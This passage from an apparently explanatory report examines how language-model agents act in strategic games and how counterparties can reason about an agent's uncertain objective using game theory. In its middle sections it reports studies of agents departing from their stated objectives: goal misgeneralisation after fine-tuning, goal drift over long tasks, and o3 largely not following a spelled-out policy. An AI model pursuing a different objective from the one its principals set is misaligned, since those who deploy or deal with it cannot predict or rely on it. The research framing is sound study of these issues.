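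This kind of explanation fits some of the data. Fixed considerations should matter most when the penalties are small, and the largest changes occurred at the low end of the scale. In repeated play, a fixed bias toward defection could explain why some models cooperated more as the stakes rose. However, the persona is the most obvious fixed consideration in the prompt, so a cooperative persona should make an agent more cooperative at the smallest scales, but it had the opposite effect in all five models.

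The wording may explain part of this. A "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation might be one who cooperates with the police, which in the usual story means betraying the partner. That reading would explain why Qwen and Grok responded to the personas in reverse at every scale, but not why Claude and Gemini switched direction when the penalties grew.

Han and colleagues suggest other causes, including the way models represent numbers below 1, which are rare in payoff tables, and differences in how developers train their models. Their experiment cannot separate these causes. It also covers only one game, and several of the models are the small, cheap versions that developers offer alongside stronger ones. A result for GPT-4o, an older model, suggests that the digits themselves may be the cause. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues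 (2026) kept the points in their payoff tables the same but raised the value of each point from $0.50 to as much as $5,000, and GPT-4o's choices did not change. This is only a hint, because GPT-4o hardly responded to the payoffs in those games anyway.

Sensitivity to scale also varied with the language of the prompt, by a factor of about two within each model, and four of the five models were most sensitive in English. The languages themselves may not be the cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward. Still, a counterparty that had tested an agent in English with payoffs in the thousands would know little about how it plays in French with fractional payoffs.

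### Roles that override payoffs

An assigned role can have an even larger effect. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had language models play an environmental policy game with four roles: an industrialist who can pollute or produce cleanly, a government that can regulate, an activist who can campaign, and a citizen who can buy cheap or green products. Each player chooses one of two actions without seeing the others' choices. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs make the four environmentally harmful choices a Nash equilibrium. In one of these, a trade embargo cuts off green technology and makes polluting extremely profitable. In the other 41 scenarios, the four green choices are an equilibrium.

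Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether the prompt described each role's motives and whether it included the full payoff table. In the 12 harmful scenarios, agents whose prompts described their motives almost never reached an equilibrium, even when they could see the table. When the prompt included the table but not the motives, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in 90% of 60 runs and Qwen-7B in 65%, while Llama-8B and Mistral-7B never did.

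The 41 green scenarios are evidence against the view that Qwen-32B follows its payoffs when it has no role description. Under that condition, it reached an equilibrium in 96% of runs when it had to guess the payoffs from the story, but in only 17% when it could see them in a table. An agent that chose best responses should have done better with the table. The individual agents were less erratic than the 17% suggests, because one wrong choice out of four is usually enough to prevent an equilibrium. If the four choices were independent and equally reliable, each agent would have chosen correctly 64% of the time. The table listed four payoffs for each of 16 outcomes, which may have been too much for models of this size. All four models tested are small by current standards, so these results may not hold for larger ones.

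The 12 harmful scenarios are more worrying for a counterparty. Firms routinely give their agents a name, a manner and a role, such as a friendly adviser or a tough negotiator. A counterparty that knows the agent's payoffs but not its role could confidently predict the wrong action.

### Training an agent on a utility function

If a prompt does not reliably give an agent an objective, training might. Lu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, first measuring how it behaved without the training. One of their games is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. In one version, if the first player has cooperated, the second can cooperate too, which gives each player 45 points, or defect, which gives the second player 90 points and the first 10. Before the training, GPT-4o cooperated in 90% of sessions, while human participants in an earlier experiment did so 15%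 of the time.

Lu and colleagues then fitted a utility function to GPT-4o's choices. The function mainly deducts about 0.61 points for every point by which GPT-4o finishes ahead of the other player. Ignoring the smaller terms, defecting in this version is worth 90 − 0.61 × (90 − 10), or about 41, less than the 45 from cooperating. The function is an estimate of GPT-4o's operative objective, but Lu and colleagues offer it only as a summary of the model's behaviour, not as a claim about its internal workings.

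Their prompt framed the decisions as earning points but did not describe GPT-4o as selfish, so its generosity did not violate the prompt. But when they changed the prompt to describe it as purely self-interested, it still cooperated at high rates, and its choices still bore little relation to the payoffs.

For the training, they worked out what a self-interested player would do in 400 versions of the same game, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the answers together with the reasoning. They assumed that 28% of second players cooperate after a cooperative first move and 11% after a defection, which were the rates among the human participants. In one version, mutual cooperation pays 81 each, mutual defection pays 38 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the other 34. The first player's expected points are

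- 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 for cooperating
- 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 for defecting

A self-interested player should therefore cooperate when it moves first. When it moves second, it should always defect.

After training, the agent always defected when it moved second, but it also always cooperated when it moved first, even where its stated beliefs made that a mistake. In the version with 90 and 45 points, mutual defection gives each player 15 points. The agent put the chance of the second player cooperating at 50% if it cooperated itself and at 47% if it defected. By those estimates, cooperating was worth 27.5 points (0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 10) and defecting about 50 (0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15). Lu and colleagues suspect that the agent had picked up a habit of cooperating first, because that was the right answer in many of the training examples. This looks like a small case of goal misgeneralisation,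 which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines as behaviour that achieves the intended objective in training but pursues a different one in use.

The agent also did badly in a game that the training did not cover. In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. Here the proposer could offer an equal split, for 50 points each, or keep 85 and offer 15, and each player got 10 if the responder rejected the offer. A self-interested responder should accept 15, because it is more than 10. Before the training, GPT-4o accepted the offer of 15 in 54% of sessions. After the training, the supposedly self-interested agent never accepted it. A proposer who relied on the agent's utility function would have offered 15 and got 10 points, instead of 50 from an equal split.

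Lu and colleagues trained a second agent on a moral utility function, which gives half its weight to the agent's own payoff and half to the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does. The function they later fitted to this agent's choices gives 41% of the weight to the moral part, close to the intended 50%. But the fitted function also includes a sizeable penalty for finishing ahead of the other player, which was not in the function used for training. They then had the agents set prices against a competitor. The self-interested agent charged the competitive price when the prompt favoured competition and charged more when the prompt hinted at collusion. Untrained GPT-4o reacted even more strongly to the choice of prompt, so the training reduced the agents' dependence on wording but did not eliminate it.

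### What reasoning models change

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, behave more like the rational, self-interested player of textbook game theory. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini without any special training. Both models almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game, and their choices fitted their stated beliefs about the other player. A counterparty that assumed pure self-interest would have predicted their choices much better than GPT-4o's.

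Yet o3-mini completed only half of what was possible when Yadav and colleagues told it to maximise group revenue. Reasoning models may pursue their own payoff more readily than a group's. The response of o3 to the sharing bonus supports this idea, but that of o3-mini hardly does, since it gained less from the bonus than from clearer instructions. The sharing game is also harder than the points games, because it needs 20 rounds of record-keeping rather than one short calculation.

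A model can also have the information it needs for a best response and still fail to use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes how researchers used simple classifiers to read what language models represented internally during games with hidden information. The models often contained useful information about the game but did not keep it stable or act on it reliably, even though the only remaining step was to compare the expected payoffs of two actions using a table in the prompt. With GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between what the model represented and how it acted largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. Stronger models may well overcome this failure of competence, but a counterparty should still be wary of assuming that an agent that plays well in a simple game will play well in a more complicated one.

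### Longer tasks and larger groups

Most of these games last a few rounds, while agents at work may take hundreds of steps. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal over a long task. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, even a small difference between the intended objective and the one an agent has learned can affect many later actions before anyone notices. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of departing from its objective at each step, the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The steps are unlikely to be independent, though. In the games of Han and colleagues, agents tended to repeat their own last move, which would make departures rarer than this calculation suggests but longer once they began.

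Yadav and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they repeated their game with 10 and 30 rounds. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 77% of the maximum in the short game and 83% in the long one, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 66% to 61% and GPT-5-mini from 66% to 39%. The prompt restates the goal every round, which should help against drift, so these declines may reflect the difficulty of handling a longer record of messages. DeepSeek-R1 also fell from over 40% of the maximum with ten agents to 20% with twenty. An agent that met a counterparty's expectations in a small trial could therefore fall short of them in a larger market, even with the same model and instructions.

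It is unclear whether closer supervision in training would prevent drift. One method rewards a model for each sound reasoning step, not just for the final answer. The evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cautions that this evidence does not show the method can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its progress. A good harness could restate the objective at every step or check each offer against it. The experiments above use fairly simple harnesses, so they may underestimate how faithfully a well-built commercial agent would follow its objective. For the same reason, a counterparty can learn little from them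 about an agent whose harness it has not seen.

### Vague instructions and reasonable readings

Many of these departures might be reasonable readings of vague instructions. A person whose manager says "maximise the company's revenue" does not usually stop their own work to answer every colleague's request. The prompt in the sharing game also shows every agent's revenue on a board, which could easily suggest a competition. When Yadav and colleagues hid the board, along with some other information, most models improved, and GPT-5-mini completed 49% more tasks.

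Yadav and colleagues tested this possibility more directly by spelling out the best policy in the prompt: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. If vague instructions were the only problem, this should have closed the gap between the basic result and the maximum. It closed about two thirds of the gap for DeepSeek-R1, slightly less for GPT-5-mini, and only about a sixth for o3. Even when told to send what others requested, o3 answered 57% of requests, no more than before. That rate does not prove that o3 defied the instruction, because an agent may skip a request that someone else has already answered, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 82% of the maximum with the same response rate. But o3 reached only 31%, and it is hard to see how its reading of three plain steps could justify that.

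The objection is much stronger for the policy game. An activist's role description gives the agent one motive and the payoff table gives it another, so when the two conflict, an agent that follows its role is still following an instruction. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven wordings of the roles, some of which put more emphasis on the payoffs, and found that a typical scenario produced two or more different outcomes depending on the wording. Ambiguity explains the rescaling results less well, because "minimise your penalty" may be open to several readings but is worded the same at every scale. Cooperation also rose when the model was told to be selfish, which should not have happened if it considered a penalty of 0.02 too small to matter.

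When an agent departs from its stated objective, its principal has good reason to care whether it interpreted the objective reasonably, because the remedy may be a better briefing. This matters less to a counterparty, which has to predict what the agent will do and cannot rewrite its instructions. When an agent refuses 15 points because it has its own idea of self-interest, the proposer loses 40 points whether or not that idea is defensible. It would help the proposer to know in advance which interpretation the agent will adopt, but eight models given the same wording produced eight different results in the sharing game.

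## Dealing with an agent whose objective is uncertain

A counterparty that does not know which objective an agent will act on can still plan if it can assign probabilities to the possible objectives. Harsanyi (1967) set out the standard method in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. He had to deal with a regress, because what player A should do depends on what A thinks player B wants, but also on what A thinks B thinks A wants, and so on. He avoided it by imagining a lottery before the game that draws each player's type, meaning its objective and beliefs, from a population of possible types. Each player sees only its own type, but all players know the lottery's odds.

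The imaginary lottery lets a player treat an unknown objective much like an opponent's unseen hand of cards, a problem game theorists already knew how to handle. The player works out what the opponent would do with each possible hand, weights the results by how likely each hand is, and chooses the action that does best on average.

### An agent that might always dare

In the contract version of Chicken, suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B has its stated payoffs, a 30% chance that B is timid and never dares, and a 10% chance that B always dares. If a B with its stated payoffs dares with probability x, then the overall probability that B dares is q = 0.1 + 0.6x. A should swerve when q exceeds its threshold of 1/6, which happens if A thinks x is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

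An ordinary B makes a similar calculation about A, and more than one outcome is still possible. If everyone expects A to dare, an ordinary B swerves, q is 0.1, and A averages 3.6 points by daring and 2.8 by swerving. If everyone expects A to swerve, an ordinary B dares, q is 0.7, and A averages 1.6 points by swerving and −4.8 by daring. Both outcomes are equilibria, so A's list of types does not determine which agent swerves.

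The type that always dares is a committed type, which follows its rule whatever the ordinary payoffs are. Harsanyi's method can represent this type even though it makes no choice, because the method treats an action that a player cannot take as one with a payoff so low that the player would never take it. The method therefore models an agent that can only dare as one that would suffer an enormous loss by swerving.

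If A believes there is more than a 1/6 chance that B is this type, it should swerve whatever the other types do. At 20%, for example, daring yields 2.2 points and swerving 2.6 even if every other type swerves, and the gap widens if some of them dare. An ordinary B that knows about A's doubt can therefore dare safely and collect 5 points. In the only remaining equilibrium, A swerves. A's doubt about B's objective makes the encounter easier to predict, but to A's disadvantage. Because B benefits, its principal has a reason to encourage the doubt.

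Even a very unlikely committed type can matter if B deals with a long series of counterparties who can each see its record. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a proof whose central step also works in Chicken. A counterparty dares only if it puts the chance of B's daring at 1/6 or less. If B then dares, Bayes' rule makes the committed type at least six times as likely as before. If that type's initial probability is 1 in 1,000, three such crashes raise it to at least 6, then 36, then 216 in 1,000, which is above 1/6. So if B always dares, it can crash at most three times before every later counterparty swerves.

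B scores 10 points less by crashing than by giving way, but 4 points more in each later encounter, so an ordinary B makes up for three crashes within eight later encounters. Its counterparties may never find out whether it is committed, but they learn that it will dare, which is all they need to know to choose their move.

The result is less secure when both sides care about the long run. Wolitzky describes a repeated game in which two equally patient players both want to coordinate on the same action, and each has a small chance of being committed to that action. Even so, the game has an equilibrium in which both get almost nothing.

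### How a small doubt can sustain cooperation

Doubt about B left A with fewer points in Chicken, but such doubt can benefit both players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that in each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Suppose also that it is common knowledge that there will be exactly ten rounds and that each player cares only about its own points. Both will defect in the tenth round, since there is no later round in which cooperation could be rewarded. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they will defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so they will defect from the first round on.

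People in experiments often cooperate for much of a prisoners' dilemma that is repeated a fixed number of times. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that self-interested players could do the same if one of them thought there was a small chance that the other was committed to tit-for-tat, a rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

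The effect already appears with two rounds. Let d be the chance that B plays tit-for-tat. An ordinary B defects in both rounds, because A will defect in the second round whatever happens. If A cooperates first, it gets 3 and then 4 from tit-for-tat, but 0 and then 1 from an ordinary B. If A defects first, it gets 4 and then 1 from tit-for-tat, and 1 in each round from an ordinary B. On average, A gets

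- 7d + 1(1 − d) = 1 + 6d for cooperating first
- 5d + 2(1 − d) = 2 + 3d for defecting first

Cooperating first is better when d exceeds 1/3.

In a longer game, a smaller chance is enough. If B is an ordinary agent that always defects, A loses only one point by trying cooperation, however long the game is, because A can defect from then on. If B plays tit-for-tat, each extra round of cooperation earns A 2 points more than mutual defection would. In a game of N rounds, cooperating until the last round, or until B defects, therefore beats constant defection when d exceeds 1/(2N − 1). That is about 5% for ten rounds and 0.5% for a hundred.

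An ordinary B also has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. With three rounds and a d of 40%, B can get 8 points by cooperating in the first round (3), defecting in the second while A is still cooperating (4), and defecting again in the last (1). If B defected at once, A would know that B was ordinary, and B would get only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. A knows that an ordinary B will imitate tit-for-tat at first, but A still averages 6.4 points by cooperating in the first round and at most 6.2 by defecting.

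Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on d but not on the length of the game. With these payoffs, both players cooperate whenever more than 3 + 5/d rounds remain, excluding equilibria that another equilibrium improves on. If d is 1%, the limit is 503 rounds, so the players would cooperate for about 95% of a 10,000-round game. Kreps and colleagues say their limits are loose, so defection may well be rarer. If it were common knowledge that B was ordinary, both would defect throughout and get 1 point per round instead of nearly 3. Without common knowledge, cooperation can survive even when A knows that B is ordinary and B knows that A knows.

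The effect depends on what the players are uncertain about. Kreps and colleagues find that both players still defect throughout if the only uncertainty is about how much one of them values the outcome of each round. If each player might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. It also doesn't help an agent to be suspected of always giving in. Wolitzky also cites a 1986 theorem that, with a suitably chosen committed type, long games can support almost any average payoffs that are better for both players than mutual defection. A counterparty therefore needs to know which unusual types are plausible, which the theory does not specify.

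Doubt about when the game ends can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly with human subjects and found that it seemed to predict the subjects' behaviour well.

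### Language models near the last round

The evidence for language models is harder to interpret. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play repeated games, including a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma whose length was stated in the prompt. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Affonso likens this to the reputation-building in the 1982 result. However, an agent that had only learned to defect in the last round, without working out what this implies for the round before, would behave the same way. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

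Smaller models probably do not reason as the 1982 result requires. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but none of the models used backward induction. Experimenters can also misread sustained cooperation. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that compared cooperation rates of 89% to 95% with the prediction for a game of known length. Nobody had told the models how long the game was, so cooperating could have been a best response.

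A counterparty can learn from Gemini 3 Pro's record without knowing what the model was doing. Nine rounds of cooperation were no evidence of what it would do in the tenth, so it would be sensible not to leave the largest delivery for the last round of a contract.

### When the objective does not matter

A counterparty can choose well without any view of the agent's objective if it has a dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and sometimes better. Defecting in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example.

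Chicken has no dominant action, but A may be able to create one. Suppose A finds a backup supplier, so that it gets 2 points instead of −9 if the contract lapses. Daring now yields 5 − 3q and swerving yields 3 − 2q, so daring is better at every q. A still cannot predict whether the contract will go through, but its choice no longer depends on that prediction.

Auction rules can give every bidder a dominant action. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose A's firm values a used delivery van at $10,000, and nothing the other bidders know would change that figure (economists call this a private value). A should bid exactly $10,000:

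- If it bids $11,000, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between $10,000 and $11,000. Against a rival bid of $10,500, A wins and loses $500 on the purchase.
- If it bids $9,000, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between $9,000 and $10,000. Against a rival bid of $9,500, A misses a gain of $500.

This advice holds whatever the rivals want. A spiteful rival might bid $9,900 to make A pay more, which would cut A's gain to $100, but no other bid by A would have done better. If the winner had to pay its own bid instead, A would want to bid just above its strongest rival, so it would have to guess what that rival wanted.

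The 25 models in Affonso's experiments bid close to their true values in second-price auctions, and they differed much more in how much they cooperated than in how they played competitive games. A counterparty that can choose the setting may therefore find agents easier to predict in an auction than in an open-ended partnership.

The argument requires private values. If the other bidders have inspected the van and A has not, a low bid from them may mean that the engine is worn out. The van's value to A then depends on what they know, and A has to interpret their bids, so their objectives matter to A again.

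### Rules that assume less

Economists have tried to extend this advantage beyond a single kind of auction. Robert Wilson, who co-authored the 1982 result, argued in 1987 that game theorists assume far too much common knowledge, such as the exact probabilities one trader assigns to another's preferences. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," he wrote. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from this passage. The Wilson doctrine, as economists call it, is roughly that good trading rules should not depend on details like these probabilities.

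A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' choices into an outcome. Designers traditionally assumed a short list of types with known probabilities, then looked for the rules that did best on average. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, asked when rules produce the intended outcome for every possible list of types, including every set of beliefs participants might hold about each other. In a broad class of cases, the rules must make honest reporting a best response to the others' honest reporting, even for a participant who knows everyone's type. With private values, this means giving everyone a dominant action. The condition is not necessary in some other cases, including some where the participants' payments must balance.

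In practice, it matters what agents know about each other. In the textbook model with private values, a seller expects the same revenue from a second-price auction as from one in which the winner pays its own bid. Bergemann and Morris report that this no longer holds if each bidder also has a rough idea of its rival's value, and that neither format is then reliably better for the seller. AI agents that look up their rivals before bidding would often have this kind of information.

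Robust rules can prevent trades that would benefit both agents. In the rice market, suppose a trading platform fixes the price at $1.50 and a sale goes through only if both agents accept. Each agent's dominant action is to accept if the price is within its own limit, and neither gains by bluffing. But a buyer with a limit of $1.40 and a seller with a limit of $1.00 would not trade, although a sale at $1.20 would leave each 20 cents better off. They might have reached that price by bargaining, but they could also have failed to agree if one of them bluffed too hard.

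### Where the odds come from

A counterparty without a dominant action has to rely on the probabilities it assigns to the agent's possible objectives. Harsanyi's method assumes that both sides start from the same probabilities, though he recognised that they might not. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, he distinguished games in which a single set of probabilities can account for all the players' beliefs from games in which none can, and recommended assuming that a game is of the first kind unless there is a special reason not to.

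The assumption matters in Chicken. Suppose A puts the chance of a committed B at 5% and expects an ordinary B to swerve, so A dares. B, however, believes that everyone puts this chance at 20%. An ordinary B therefore expects A to swerve and dares too. Both get −9, even though each reasoned correctly from its own odds.

Common odds are at least plausible with people and established firms, because Harsanyi's imaginary population resembles a real one. A wholesaler who has dealt with a thousand retailers knows roughly how many pay late, and the retailers know it too. There are special reasons to be cautious about assuming common odds with AI agents.

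A new model has no record of its own, and its predecessor's record may be misleading. In Affonso's cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and the later GPT-5 Mini only 6%, while Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over several generations. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, but a counterparty could not have known in advance which developer's record would carry over.

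Copies of one model may also share the same fault, so dealing with many of them may not spread A's risk. Suppose A always dares against 100 agents, each of which has an independent 10% chance of being committed to daring and otherwise swerves. A can expect about ten crashes and a total of about 360 points. Now suppose the 100 agents are copies of one model, with a 10% chance that all of them are committed and a 90% chance that none are. The average is still 360, but A gets either 500 points or −900.

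A fault is easier to detect when all the copies share it. If A meets the copies one at a time, it learns the type of all the others from the first crash, and can then swerve 99 times and finish with 90 points. If the agents were independent, A could learn nothing about the next agent from a crash with one. The danger is greatest when A commits itself to many copies at once.

Using agents from different developers may not remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because both face the same outcomes. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any such measure depends on how we expect independent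 models to behave, and on which models and questions we include. Affonso also found large differences between developers, which suggests that models can share forecasting errors and still cooperate at very different rates.

The hardest case is an objective that the counterparty did not consider. If A considers only an ordinary B and one that always dares, a single swerve rules out the second. But B might belong to a third type, which swerves over small contracts and dares over large ones. Small contracts would then lead A to conclude wrongly that B is ordinary. Bayes' rule cannot correct this mistake, because a type that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Such a type is plausible, since Han and colleagues found that rescaling the payoffs alone changed how often models cooperated.

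Zhou (2025) notes that some uncertainty is impossible to quantify or too complex to form beliefs about, and that this calls for rules that perform well without such beliefs. A cautious counterparty can apply this idea on a small scale by reserving some probability for types it has not thought of and assuming the worst about them. If A reserves 10% and assumes that all unlisted types dare, it should dare only if the listed types together have less than about a 7% chance of daring. If A reserves more than 1/6, it should swerve whatever the listed types are likely to do. No formula gives the right size for the reserve. This is a good argument for paying for a backup supplier, because A could then dare regardless of the reserve it chose.

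## What common knowledge of objectives requires and what it gives

Even if A knows exactly which payoffs B acts on and that B chooses best responses, A may still be unable to predict B, because B's choice depends on what B expects A to do, and so on what B knows about A's objective. How much these further layers of knowledge matter varies widely from one game to another.

### One more level for each step

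In Conitzer and Oesterheld's game of service quality, each agent earns a bonus for undercutting the other. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. The table shows A's payoffs for the four highest qualities on the scale from 0 to 7.

| | B chooses 7 | B chooses 6 | B chooses 5 | B chooses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 7** | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **A chooses 6** | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| **A chooses 5** | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
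| **A chooses 4** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

A never has a good reason to choose 7. If B chooses 7 or 6, 6 is better for A than 7, and if A is sure that B will choose less than 6, some lower quality is better for A than either. A can work this out from its own payoffs alone.

To rule out 6 as well, A must be sure that B won't choose 7, so it must know B's payoffs and know that B acts on them. To rule out 5, A must be sure that B won't choose 6. B rules out 6 only if it knows A's payoffs, so A must know that B knows them. Each further step down takes one more level of "knows that the other knows". With k levels of knowledge, A can justify choosing up to 6 − k, so it needs six levels to rule out everything but 0. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same argument would take 99 levels.

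The agents and their customers would be better off if this knowledge stopped after a few levels. With two levels each, A could reasonably choose 4, expecting B to choose 5. If B reasoned the same way, the quality would be 4 and each agent would get 6 points, instead of the 2 each gets when both choose 0.

### What an equilibrium needs

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players have to know for a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists had long assumed that it requires common knowledge, and Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that this assumption underlies all of game theory. The 1995 paper withdrew that claim.

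If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. No player needs to know another's objective. In a game of chicken, for example, if A is certain that B will swerve, A can dare without knowing why B swerves.

Players are rarely that certain, so Aumann and Brandenburger work with conjectures, the probabilities that a player assigns to the others' actions. For two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know

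- the payoffs of both,
- that both are rational, and
- the conjectures of both.

Here, knowing something means assigning it probability 1. Mutual knowledge is enough, so neither player has to know that the other knows any of this.

Chicken shows why the theorem holds. Suppose A puts the chance of B's daring at 1/2, and B knows this. That is above A's threshold of 1/6, so B must expect A to swerve. If A knows that B expects this, A can work out that B will dare, which contradicts A's estimate. Only three pairs of conjectures avoid such a contradiction, and they are the three equilibria of Chicken: both players are sure that A will dare and B will swerve, both are sure of the reverse, or each puts the chance of the other's daring at 1/6.

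Knowing what someone else expects is a demanding condition, but Aumann and Brandenburger suggest how it might be met. A car buyer may know what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain, and therefore what he expects of her. He may not know that she knows, so the knowledge is mutual but not common. Aumann and Brandenburger don't want to make too much of this example, but it fits AI agents fairly well. If an agent knows that its counterparty relies on a marketplace's published record of how often each model gives way, it also knows roughly what the counterparty expects.

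The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. But Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that the theorem fails if any condition is dropped.

### When a third agent joins

With three or more players, the conjectures must be common knowledge, not just mutual knowledge, and the players must have a common prior. A common prior means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge.

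An example adapted from Aumann and Brandenburger shows what can go wrong. Agents A and B each pick heads or tails. A wins a point if they match, and B wins one if they don't. A third agent, C, can take 2 points or bet on a match, which earns 3 points if A and B match and nothing otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, A and B each pick heads half the time, independently of each other. The bet is then worth 1.5 points on average, so C takes the 2 points.

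But C may think that A and B match three quarters of the time, perhaps because both run on the same model. C then values the bet at 2.25 points and takes it. This choice is not part of any Nash equilibrium, even though all three can agree that A and B are each equally likely to pick heads or tails, and their payoffs and rationality can be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger construct one version in which the conjectures are mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, and another in which they are common knowledge but the players lack a common prior.

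Checking whether a group of agents has a common prior would be hard. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proves that in finite models, if players agree on what is possible, almost any beliefs about one another's beliefs, up to any finite level, are consistent with a common prior. Questioning the agents about their beliefs, however many levels deep, would therefore not establish whether they have one. A counterparty in a market with many agents has less reason to expect equilibrium play than one facing a single agent, even if everyone's objectives are public.

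### Crashing with nothing hidden

Common knowledge of payoffs and rationality leaves only one choice in the game of service quality, but it doesn't rule out any action in Chicken. Daring is the best response to swerving, and swerving is the best response to daring, so A can justify either action with some belief about what B will do. A may dare because it thinks B expects this and will swerve, and B may dare for the same reason. They then crash, even though each knew the other's objective perfectly and reasoned correctly from what it expected.

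Even if they know each other's conjectures, both may still dare in the equilibrium where each dares one time in six.

Conitzer and Oesterheld warn AI developers that each agent may play its part in an equilibrium that is slightly better for itself than for the others, and that the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. The problem grows when the agents meet repeatedly, because repeated games usually have far more equilibria.

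A rule about actions can determine the outcome when payoffs alone do not. Suppose a marketplace requires the seller's agent to give way whenever both sides would otherwise insist. If each agent expects the other to follow this rule, each does best by following it too, even though the rule doesn't refer to anyone's objective.

Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, examine how many levels of this kind of knowledge different tasks need. One example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have incomplete information. A player who knows a partner's strategy can learn something from the partner's move. But the partner can safely make certain moves only if it knows that the player will interpret them correctly, which requires knowing that the player knows its strategy. Sierra Miranda and Studer also show that strategies have to be common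 knowledge for a task in which agents must all settle on the same one of two values.

### The email game

The game of service quality takes six levels of knowledge to solve. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a situation in which no finite number of levels is enough. Two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. In the simplified version below, the missing information is A's objective.

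Two purchasing agents, A and B, can each place half of a bulk order or wait. An agent that waits gets 0 points. A's principal is equally likely to want the order or not, and only A knows which. If the principal doesn't want it, A waits. If the principal does want it, each agent gets 2 points when both order. An agent that orders alone loses 3 points, so an agent should order only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to order.

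When A's principal wants the order, A's email system automatically sends B's system a message saying so. Each system then confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. At least ten messages arrive in about 90% of exchanges. Each agent sees only how many messages its own system sent and received.

- Suppose B has received nothing. Either A's principal doesn't want the order (a 50% chance at the outset) or A's message went missing (0.5%). B is about 99% sure that A will wait, so B waits.
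- Suppose A has sent its message and heard nothing back. Either the message went missing (1%) or it arrived and B's confirmation went missing (99% × 1% = 0.99%). The chance that A's own message went missing is 1/1.99, or about 50.25%, and if it did, B has received nothing and will wait. The chance that B orders is therefore at most 49.75%. That is below 60%, so A waits.
- Suppose B has received one message and confirmed it, but heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, there is a 50.25% chance that the confirmation went missing. If it did, A has heard nothing back and will wait, so B waits.

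The same argument holds for any number of messages. After a hundred messages, each agent knows that the other knows, many levels deep, that A's principal wants the order, and both still wait. If the principal's wish were common knowledge, both could order and get 2 points each.

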